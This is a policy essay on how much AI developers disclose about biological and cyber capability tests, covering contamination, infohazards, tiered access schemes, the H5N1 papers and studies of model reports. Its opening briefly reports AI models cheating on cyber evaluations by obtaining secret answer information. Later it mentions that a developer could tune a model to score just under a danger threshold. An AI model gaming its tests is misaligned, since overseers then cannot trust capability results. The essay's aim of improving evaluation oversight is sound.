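Contamination and gaming are reasons to withhold test content because they make a test less accurate. Answers can reach a model through its training data, but a model can also look for them during the test. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for cyber skills had obtained secret information they could use to cheat. CSIS says the information helped them cheat. OpenAI's preliminary account doesn't quantify the effect on scores, so the incident doesn't show how much this kind of cheating can distort them. A day later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*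 that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated.

Both reports concern cyber tests, in which a model acts on computers. A multiple-choice biology test gives a model much less opportunity to obtain the answers, but the reports still support keeping answers away from models under test. The information in the OpenAI case was already secret, so testers have to store answers securely as well as not publish them.

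The risk of contamination justifies keeping test questions and answers from models, the people who train them and the open web, but only until the developer retires the test. It does not justify withholding the number of attempts or the margin of error, or keeping the questions from a reviewer who reads them in a locked room, since that does not contaminate the test.

Commercial confidentiality protects the company. Bostrom uses the term "intellectual property hazard" for the danger that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property. A contractor that sells tests could lose its business if others used them for free. The public also has some interest in this protection, since fewer firms will write expensive tests if they cannot earn back the cost. But a confidentiality agreement can usually protect the property while a reviewer examines it.

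| Material | Misuse | Contamination or gaming | Commercial confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes, if they pick out hard steps | Yes, while the test is in use | Yes, from competitors |
| Answer key | Yes, if the answers are hard to find | Yes, while the test is in use | Yes, from competitors |
| Rubric | Yes for its contents, no for its scale | Yes for its contents, while the test is in use | Yes, from competitors |
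| Transcripts | Yes, if they contain correct hazardous advice | Yes, if they repeat questions or answers | In part, where they reveal private tools |
| Overall score | Rarely | No | Weakly |

Companies seldom have to say whether they are withholding test content to protect the public or to protect their lead over rivals, and the two reasons are easy to confuse. CSIS, for example, asks developers to disclose enough for auditing without enabling misuse or the theft of intellectual property. A reader who knows only that a company withheld a rubric "for safety" cannot tell which reason applied. Bostrom himself warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on secrecy. Developers also leave out some details that would not help an attacker.

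### When publication helps defenders

Computer security experts have long argued that publishing a weakness makes everyone safer. Many AI researchers used this argument in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether the argument applies to AI.

Disclosing flaws works for software because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the weakness completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own anyway. In other fields, a fix can be slow or unavailable. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. A design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker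 against nuclear weapons. Knowing more about how to make a dangerous virus might not lead to protection against it either, since scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't count benefits outside security, such as scientific progress, and they note that openness helps outsiders hold AI laboratories to account. Their conclusion alone therefore doesn't settle whether to publish a test.

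Some material from AI tests does resemble a software flaw. If a tester finds a way past the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can fix the flaw once for every user. Publishing the method after the fix carries little risk and may help other developers. The developer can't fix the danger from biological advice in the test transcript in the same way. The few defenders who need that advice are easy to identify, so a developer can usually send it to them directly.

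Publication can also alert defenders to a danger they have missed. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. Some experts thought the work should not have been published, while others thought publication was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues would set a higher bar for publishing such work because the worst outcome threatens civilisation. An AI developer can often warn defenders by publishing a high score and the test's general subject without the questions.

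Even proving that a closed test is wrong can be hazardous, because a critic who believes the test underestimates a danger might want to demonstrate that danger. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, because a practical demonstration may worsen the information hazard. Critics in biology therefore cannot always answer a company's claim with the kind of direct proof that the face recognition auditors produced.

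### What secrecy costs biosecurity itself

Some of the best criticism of secrecy comes from people who accept that the hazard is real. In 2023 a researcher posted *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and funds much work on catastrophic pandemics. In the post, the researcher complains that junior researchers defer to senior ones whose reasons they cannot examine. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous, and they find it hard to correct a junior colleague without spreading the information in question. One biosecurity researcher quoted in the post describes a "gospel" of a few approved projects that newcomers focus on while neglecting others.

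The post uses protective equipment to illustrate the problem. At 500 dollars each, powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost 40 billion dollars and last about five years. To justify that spending, advocates would have to explain which attacks ordinary equipment could not stop, but they feel unable to discuss this. A professor sympathetic to the movement could not see how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

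Test developers face a similar risk. If only a small circle of experts are allowed to see the threat model and the questions, they may share a mistaken idea of where beginners fail, and nobody outside the circle can object. The post is a set of personal observations, several of them anonymous, so it does not show how common the damage is, but strikingly, the reports come from people inside the circle.

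A grant-maker who commented on the post thought that much of the secrecy had causes other than hazard, such as lack of time, donor relations and public relations, and that his own organisation could safely share more. Another commenter argued that advocates can justify most pandemic policies by pointing to natural outbreaks or laboratory accidents, without describing an attack. That argument works less well for a capability test, which is meant to measure help with deliberate harm. The post recommends clearer guidance and a closed forum, and says it is not a call for less caution.

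Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy led researchers to misjudge the size of a danger. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but withholding it also limited how many groups could work on one. When other laboratories received the organism and tested it, their results contradicted the original findings on how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked.

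This case shows AI developers that experts can sincerely claim something is dangerous and be wrong, and that withholding the evidence delays the correction. It also somewhat supports restricted access, because other laboratories that had received samples made the correction.

Lewis and colleagues warn that a loud argument about whether to release information, such as the dispute over two bird flu papers, can draw attention to it. Bostrom similarly notes that clumsy censorship drew readers to *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that the government tried to ban. Developers would therefore do better to decide what to withhold before they write the test, and to describe the withheld part in terms too general to draw attention to any one method.

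### Questions that public models can already answer

Public AI models weaken the case for withholding hazardous test content. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had outperformed experts on various biology and chemistry tests. If anyone can get the right answer by asking a model, a capable reader seems unlikely to lack the information.

This argument is good for some answer keys but much weaker for questions. A beginner can get an answer only if he knows what to ask, and he can learn that from a set of expert questions. Even if a model would supply the information, it may be missing from the plans of someone who has never thought of it. Publishing the questions can therefore create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even when the answers are freely available.

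A model's answer is also not always as useful as an answer key, because a beginner may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake but has reason to trust a key written by experts. Many public models refuse hazardous questions, so a score from a version without safeguards does not show what ordinary users can obtain.

Shevlane and Dafoe object more broadly to the excuse that the information is mostly public already. Each publication may add only a little, and each researcher may expect someone else to publish soon, but the additions accumulate. They recommend that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do.

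These replies weaken as models improve. If a freely downloadable model without safeguards answers a question reliably and explains how to check the answer, withholding the answer key protects very little. If the model can also work out from a vague request which steps are difficult, publishing the questions reveals little more. Lewis and colleagues note that information can become more or less hazardous over time, so a developer that withheld a test in 2024 because of misuse risk needs to check whether that reason still holds.

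## The case for sorting disclosure into tiers

Lewis and colleagues' rule, to disclose hazardous information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors, implies that different people should see different parts of a test. A virologist at a government institute might see the rubric, while the public sees the score, the margin of error and the reason for the cut-off. Many people on both sides could accept this, because the ethics researchers already let a dataset's creators keep some material confidential, and the case for withholding material from experts is weak if they can keep it secret.

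But a company that withholds whatever it likes can also claim to use tiers. Tiered disclosure differs from ordinary secrecy only if someone has stated the rules in advance and outsiders can check whether the company followed them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum drew up its tiers for biological tests in discussions with experts and presents them as the preliminary thinking of its member companies. In the table, an asterisk marks information that may move to another tier depending on the test's results.

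| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of any human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*; techniques for enhancing the model\* |
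| Private | The developer and others who must guard against the risk, including government where appropriate | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

By default, developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an infohazard or an attention hazard. This makes sense for an answer key but is harder to defend for material with no obvious use to an attacker. A nervous reviewer can nearly always imagine such a use, and the person who wants to publish then has to prove that none exists.

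The public tier includes much of what critics ask for. A developer that fully followed the guidelines would disclose how much biology the participants in a study knew, how well people did without the model, whether the study was large enough to detect an effect, and what doubts the testers had about applying the result elsewhere.

The treatment of proxy tests is more questionable. The Forum reserves the detailed interpretation of these tests, and of what their results mean for risk, for trusted networks. Suppose the bread testers avoided sourdough and wrote questions about a harmless yeast cake instead. The public would learn that the model scored 74 per cent on cake. Whether anyone should worry depends on why the testers think a model that can rescue a cake could also rescue a loaf. That argument is the core of the case for the test's validity, but only trusted readers would see it in detail.

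The restriction exists because testers have to name the difficult steps that the two recipes share to explain why cake is a good substitute, and a beginner could use that list. The Forum also allows developers to publish some of the interpretation in general terms. It wants them to state publicly any concerns about how far the results generalise, which means readers would know the reservations about an argument they had not seen.

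Developers could safely publish more of the evidence for their validity claims. They could report how many experts compared the cake tasks with the bread tasks, how often the experts judged them equivalent, and whether models that did well on the cake questions also did well on a closed set of bread questions. None of these facts identifies a difficult step. The Forum's guidelines do not specifically ask for them.

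#### When the tier depends on the result

Of the eighteen kinds of information that the Forum lists, eight have an asterisk. A test can reveal a weakness that nobody expected, and a rule that obliged the developer to publish it anyway would be a bad rule. For example, the Forum normally wants reports to name the models tested, but not if this would direct attackers to one that gives harmful help and lacks adequate safeguards. (It would still name a model that is already public, so that outside security experts could help with the problem.)

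A developer that chooses disclosure tiers after seeing the score can also use them to hide an embarrassing result. It could avoid most suspicion of this by assigning every kind of information to a tier before the test and recording any later change and the reason for it.

Some of the experts behind the brief would have the result affect disclosure differently. They want more openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, across every category of information. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall level of risk. The face recognition auditors similarly concluded that a good result needs more support than a bad one.

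The argument works for transcripts and elicitation, because a record of failed attempts is mostly harmless and readers need it to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. It does not work for the questions and rubric, because a list of remedies written by a dozen virologists is equally useful to an attacker whether the model scored 10 per cent or 90. Developers would also have to decide how to treat results in between. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 "may" have crossed its threshold for help to novices, which is neither a claim of inability nor a clear finding of danger. And if companies published details only about harmless models, readers could take a thin report as a sign that the model was dangerous.

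### The bird flu papers

A trusted tier is useful only if its members can receive the information. In 2011 and 2012, the US government tried to arrange this for two scientific papers and failed.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts how two groups of scientists altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a model for humans. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research open to misuse, whether the journals should publish the papers.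 The board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes.

In December 2011 all 23 members voted to advise the journals to redact the papers, according to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012). The public would learn that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but only researchers who needed the experimental details would receive them. The journals agreed, *Science* on the condition that the government provide a written plan for giving the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work.

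Officials began looking for a secure way to do this. Meanwhile, in February 2012, the World Health Organization convened experts in Geneva, and most of them favoured full publication. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US institute for infectious disease research, did not support it, according to *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, a story from CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota.

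When the board met again in March, it asked about the plan. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), officials replied that they were still exploring options and had not found one. The board then reversed its advice, voting unanimously for full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. Both studies appeared in full in May and June, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

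#### Why the board changed its mind

The board had other reasons besides the missing plan. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's view that the revised papers did not seem to enable misuse in the near term. Fouchier had explained that his virus spread through the air but, like the natural strain, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board also feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding the information.

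The six dissenters reviewed the same revised paper and thought it would directly enable misuse. They doubted that anyone could use the mutations for surveillance soon, because existing systems could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave Holtcamp a blunter explanation. He said officials had discovered that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for sending the details to those who needed them and no agency would take on the job. His account is compatible with the official one, since someone who thinks a paper is only moderately dangerous has more reason to publish it if otherwise nobody would get the details.

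Every NSABB member, including the dissenters, wanted the government to build a mechanism for controlled access. Yet in November 2012 the board still described the choice as binary, between open publication and measures such as classifying the research. The lesson for AI developers is that they need to set up the middle tier before a dispute arises. Their task is easier in one respect, because a handful of reviewers may be enough to find most of the faults in a test, whereas the flu data had to reach laboratories and health officials around the world.

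The November report also lists four features that might justify restricting a flu study:

1. It produces a virus that could do substantial harm to populations of people or animals.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Someone could misuse the findings with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

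The fourth feature is the hardest to establish for an answer key. A key might help a beginner past one difficult step, but it would rarely take them from the first step to the last. The board left open whether a study must have all four features, and thought that one might outweigh the rest. Its list therefore supports keeping a key secret if it covers a decisive step, but gives much less support for keeping a whole test secret just because its subject is a virus.

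### How IBBIS holds the Microsoft data

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper whose full details could again have helped an attacker, but this time there was a place to store the sensitive ones. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, studied how DNA synthesis companies screen orders. They used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software could not reliably detect the altered sequences. They then worked with four synthesis companies to develop and test patches that greatly improved detection.

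The researchers treated the discovery much as computer security experts treat a new software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by the company's chief scientific officer, describes ten months of confidential work on tests and patches with partners in several sectors. The researchers delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes. They also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full transparency to make the work reproducible, while others wanted restraint.

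The paper was published, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. A researcher who wants them applies to IBBIS with a name, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each application, and is supposed to admit only legitimate scientists doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The material has several levels, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

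Microsoft and IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

The scheme supplies an organisation willing to do the work and money to pay for it, which the government could not find in 2012. It is weaker evidence that restricted access satisfies critics. Microsoft's account has no figures on how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused, and it mentions no appeal process. Non-disclosure terms could also stop a reader from describing a mistake in the data, unless the agreement makes an exception. The endowment is less worrying than annual funding would be, because IBBIS does not need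 to please Microsoft every year to keep it.

An AI developer could deposit a test's questions, rubrics and graded transcripts with an organisation of this kind. Each extra copy of a test still in use raises the risk of contamination, in which the answers reach a model's training data. Wittmann and colleagues did not face this problem. A depository would therefore suit retired tests best. For current ones, reviewers might have to read the material on the depository's own machines.

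### A committee to decide what to withhold

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a committee to decide whether material should be restricted at all, whereas the IBBIS committee decides who may read restricted material. The proposal is part of a wider code for AI safety research, under which researchers should publish by default, with exceptions for infohazards and commercial confidentiality. Navaie wants a formal procedure to keep researchers from using the infohazard exception as an excuse to hide whatever is inconvenient.

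The code has four levels of disclosure. At the first, researchers publish everything the law allows. At the second, they remove hazardous details before publishing and record why. At the third, vetted outsiders see the sensitive material under agreed terms. At the fourth, researchers announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk has fallen. Navaie compares this with the pharmaceutical industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the recipe for making the drug.

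Each restriction needs a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. A company's own safety team may stand in for the expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named outside reviewer. Claims that justify releasing a model need a more formal body that has permanent members and keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. A developer that cites a low biology score as a reason for release would presumably need this kind of body.

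The committee fills in and signs a template with five parts:

1. **Threat model:** who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. **Plausibility and harm:** how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do.
3. **Mitigation:** whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk.
4. **Disclosure level:** which of the four levels applies.
5. **Review:** the date or condition for considering wider release.

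If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The template can stay confidential, but a public log lists the level, the review date, the categories of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. For the hypothetical test of 200 questions about failed virus experiments, the log might record that only vetted reviewers can see the questions, the rubrics and the list of 60 steps, that three named people approved this restriction, and that they will reconsider it in June 2028. Critics could see from this entry what was missing and whom to ask about it, and it would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

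Critics can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the review date has passed. A new committee decides the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

#### Weak points in the proposal

The lead researcher sits on the committee that judges their own request for secrecy. On appeal, up to half the members could have made the original decision. If the developer also appoints the outside members, it has the same influence over them that *Outsider Oversight* found in audits where the company picks its auditor. It is also hard for appellants to show that a restriction is too broad when they can see only a list of categories.

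Still, the procedure would leave a record where today there is often none. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of outside scrutiny. None mentioned that another team had repeated the work, or that outsiders had audited or attacked its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is small enough that the true share reporting such scrutiny could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also tried the code's scoring system on eight papers, with good agreement on the scores. This did not test the committee, which so far is only a proposal.

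### What the law lets companies remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already contains a modest version of the public log. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then say what kind of redaction it made and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

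New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in 2026, largely on California's model, and the act treats redaction in much the same way.

The EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives more to the regulator and less to the public. Signatories send their full model report to the EU's AI Office, redacted only where national security law requires it. They publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike California's law, the code doesn't require signatories to describe what is missing from the public version, but they must keep their documentation for at least ten years.

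The duty to justify a redaction is valuable because all these rules allow secrecy for commercial reasons as well as for safety. A Californian company that removes a paragraph has to give some indication of which reason applies. But the duty covers only information that a company redacts from a document it has to publish. SB 53 requires a summary of the risk assessment, so a company that never put its rubric or its experts' level of agreement into the report has no redaction to describe. Most of the material in a dangerous capability test therefore falls outside the rule.

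### Who decides, who gets in and who can object

Under the Forum's guidelines, the tier is usually assigned by the developer, which benefits from some kinds of secrecy. US policy on dangerous flu research dealt with a similar conflict of interest. From 2013, according to Epstein, the health department reviewed certain risky proposals at a level above the agency that wanted to fund them, partly to make the decision more independent. But these policies worked through government grants and did not cover privately funded research. AI companies mostly pay for their own tests, so a government that wanted similarly independent decisions would need to require them by law or make them a condition of something the companies want, such as a contract.

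Moving the decision outside the company does not guarantee a better one. Holtcamp cites the bioethicist Michael Selgelid's warning that scientists generally lack the training to assess security risks. The scientists who ran the mousepox study and their editors had no access to classified information about the spread of smallpox that might have affected their judgement. A committee therefore needs people who know the biology and people who know the threat. The NSABB had both, as well as a classified briefing, and still split 12 to 6. It later called such assessments informed but subjective. If competent people disagree this much, a critic needs to see the reasons for a decision as well as the outcome, at least in general terms.

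Vetting can exclude people who would handle hazardous information safely but are unwelcome to the company. The Forum's trusted networks include rival developers and key vendors as well as government agencies and trusted researchers. An independent critic would have to be someone the network already trusts, so a competitor might read a threat model before any critic did. Open applications, like those at IBBIS, are fairer because anyone with a relevant purpose can apply. But the request for an affiliation may still count against a capable researcher who works alone or whose university the committee doesn't know.

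Biosecurity groups are working on the same question for software. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concerns tools that could help design a vaccine or a more harmful virus. Checking a user's identity and purpose is a reasonable way to protect such a tool. A scheme for AI tests also needs a rule that the committee may not reject an applicant for being likely to criticise the developer.

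Navaie's procedure lets people who want more disclosure challenge a restriction, but a biologist who thinks a developer is about to publish too much has no matching appeal. The normal process would be too slow for that biologist, so the developer could give a short notice period, showing the draft to the committee and to other holders of similar tests some weeks before publication. This would also reduce the risk that the most optimistic holder decides for everyone.

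If the committee does nothing by the June 2028 review date, Navaie's restriction continues until somebody objects, and few outsiders will track the date. Automatically releasing a list of difficult steps in virus work would be reckless. A safer rule would let the restriction continue only if the committee signs the template again and publishes a new log entry, with any missed deadline visible to everyone.

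## Whether danger explains what developers leave out

Tiers, public logs and written reasons for secrecy make sense only if developers withhold test material mainly because it is dangerous. Outsiders can check this against the model reports. If danger is the main reason, the reports should leave out hazardous questions, rubrics and detailed threat models but include harmless facts such as the number of questions and the margin of error. Companies that use the same test should also leave out much the same things, since the experts' average score is no more dangerous in one company's report than in another's.

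### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Medicine has long had a similar standard, the CONSORT guidelines, for reporting clinical trials.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
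|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model; a sample question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; which safeguards were active |
| Performance | 3 | The uncertainty in the score; the number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to interpret the results before release |

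Several criteria address known ways of misleading readers. For example, McCaslin and colleagues warn that if a developer reports only results from a model with its safeguards on, the model can look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Each criterion lists minimum elements and further elements for full credit. A report that has all the minimum elements partly satisfies the criterion. If it also has all or most of the further elements, it satisfies the criterion. A report that lacks any of the minimum elements does not satisfy it.

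A developer can also get credit for details it leaves out if it says they are sensitive and its report includes an attestation from an independent party, such as a government AI institute. In the bread test, the developer might withhold its prompts and include a statement from the institute that it had read them and found the elicitation thorough. McCaslin and colleagues identify the criteria most likely to involve hazards but accept attestations for the others too. A developer that withholds details only because they are dangerous can therefore still get full credit, as long as it lets one outsider review them and comment publicly.

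A simpler remedy for sample questions is to print one with the sensitive words, such as the name of a pathogen, blacked out. OpenAI did this in a 2024 study of biological threats.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. Under the checklist's wording, a developer that never compared its autograder with human graders could meet the relevant criterion by saying so. A bad test can therefore outscore a good one if its developer reports it more openly. This limits what a high score shows about a test, but the scores still suit the question of what developers choose to disclose.

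### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 three of STREAM's authors, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

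For most tests, two of the three scorers scored every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. For lack of time, only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. The scorers applied their own standard and accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades. The companies had written their reports before that standard existed.

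Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, which is presumably why Reed and colleagues count 23 in their overall result and not 28. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more reports for at least one test, and eight of those 16 were fully met at least once. No report even partly met the remaining seven for any test.

No company came close to 16 on any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23. Google's was 5 of 19, on two tests that published papers had already described. The danger of revealing how those two tests worked therefore does not explain why Google reported so little about them.

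All three companies also used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory problems. Google reported labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Neither kind of information is hazardous, so hazard cannot explain why each company left out what another included.

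Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human scores from published papers. The model had beaten experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did. The human scores were already public, so Google could have included them in its report.

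### The seven criteria that nobody met

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven unmet criteria: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. They illustrate the first with a private 33-question test in Anthropic's report. Anthropic described it as covering "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway".

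That description leaves open whether the questions ask a model to recall facts or reason through a plan, whether they have precise answers or call for an essay, and whether a good answer is a general summary or detailed technical instructions. A high score means very different things in these cases. A model that can list the stages of a historical weapons programme offers little more than an encyclopaedia does, while one that can plan around an obstacle may remove a real constraint on an attacker.

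One redacted question, of the kind the Frontier Model Forum recommends, would show what sort of task the test used, and nobody would expect Anthropic to publish all 33. If even one seemed too risky, Anthropic could have described the format in a sentence.

The one number it did give, the count of 33 questions, helps readers judge the results without helping an attacker. A model that answers 24 of the 33 correctly scores 73 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 85. Readers can work out from this that a ten-point difference between two models on this test means little.

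Falsification conditions are the clearest case of something developers leave out that would be safe to publish. In the bread test, the developer might write that it would have called the model dangerous if it had scored above 85 per cent, or if beginners who used it had baked twice as many edible loaves. An attacker would learn nothing about bread from this, but readers could see whether any result would have led the developer to call the model dangerous. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI already set "indicative thresholds" internally, and that Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not say how the results would combine.

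### Five times 25 per cent

Four months earlier, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had looked at the same problem across eight developers. Their *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) gave particular attention to a text-based trial in which Anthropic tested how far Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

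Anthropic expressed the result as a multiple of what people scored with only the internet, which was 25 per cent. It set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, or 125 per cent. If scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, no model could have reached the threshold, however much help it gave. The threshold may be sensible if scores can go higher, but Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not tell.

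Anthropic's report also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that this is the gain from using the model divided by the score with the model. In that case the figure is

(125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8

which is the same threshold in another form, and still leaves open whether anyone can score 125.

Anthropic had also kept the rubric for this trial private, which is easy to defend because the rubric would describe a good plan for acquiring a weapon. Disclosing the maximum score would not reveal such a plan. Ho and Berg accept that some of the secrecy is probably justified but doubt that hazard fully explains it, and this example supports their doubt. They also found that OpenAI's report on o3 did not specify whether the people who red-teamed its biological safeguards were experts.

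This does not show that Anthropic was the most secretive company. None of the tests reported by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta had its own clear threshold, so outsiders had no arithmetic to question. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI's report on o3 and a smaller model described four. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological risks but gave almost no details. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether they had run any biological tests.

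This ranking is hard to reconcile with the view that developers withhold more when the danger is greater. Anthropic published the most, even though it had just applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help would-be attackers. A company with a less capable model has less reason to withhold information on grounds of danger, and could at least say that it had run the tests.

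Where a test was public, Ho and Berg could make specific criticisms. Anthropic had described the virology test in its report as saturated, meaning models had reached the top of its useful range. Ho and Berg pointed out that the best score was then 43.8 per cent and that calling the test saturated was probably a mistake. With the closed tests, they could do little except take the companies' word. Even so, they thought Anthropic had largely been right to apply its safeguards, because the evidence was too weak to rule out the danger.

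### Sorting the omissions

The table sorts the main omissions from both studies by the reasons that could justify them: misuse, gaming (including contamination) and commercial sensitivity. The last column is a judgement about what would be defensible, since the companies' motives are mostly unknown.

| What was missing | Whose report | Reasons that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric for the acquisition trial | Anthropic | Misuse; gaming |
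| Sample questions | All three that Reed and colleagues scored | Misuse and gaming for the full text; neither for a redacted sample |
| Full details of elicitation | The same three | Misuse, in part; commercial sensitivity |
| Origin of the fivefold threshold | Anthropic | Misuse, if it rests on a detailed threat model |
| Names of five models tested in May 2024 | UK AI Security Institute | Commercial sensitivity; perhaps misuse |
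| Results that would have changed the conclusion | All three that Reed and colleagues scored | None |
| Human experts' scores | Google DeepMind | None; they were already public |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | OpenAI, Anthropic | None |
| Range of scores in the acquisition trial | Anthropic | None |
| Whether the red-teamers were experts | OpenAI | None |
| Whether the company ran biological tests | xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None |

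Six of the eleven gaps have no good justification of these kinds. That proportion is not an estimate of how much secrecy is unjustified, because both studies highlighted the gaps that seemed most important. A full list of what the companies withheld would include thousands of test items and transcripts, many of them hazardous. But the table is enough to reject the strong claim that danger accounts for what is missing, because developers left out harmless facts that critics needed as well as dangerous material.

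A developer already knows its own threshold, so it could train its model to score just below it whether or not the threshold is published. Publishing the threshold lets others notice when a score is suspiciously close.

### What the late 2026 reports disclose

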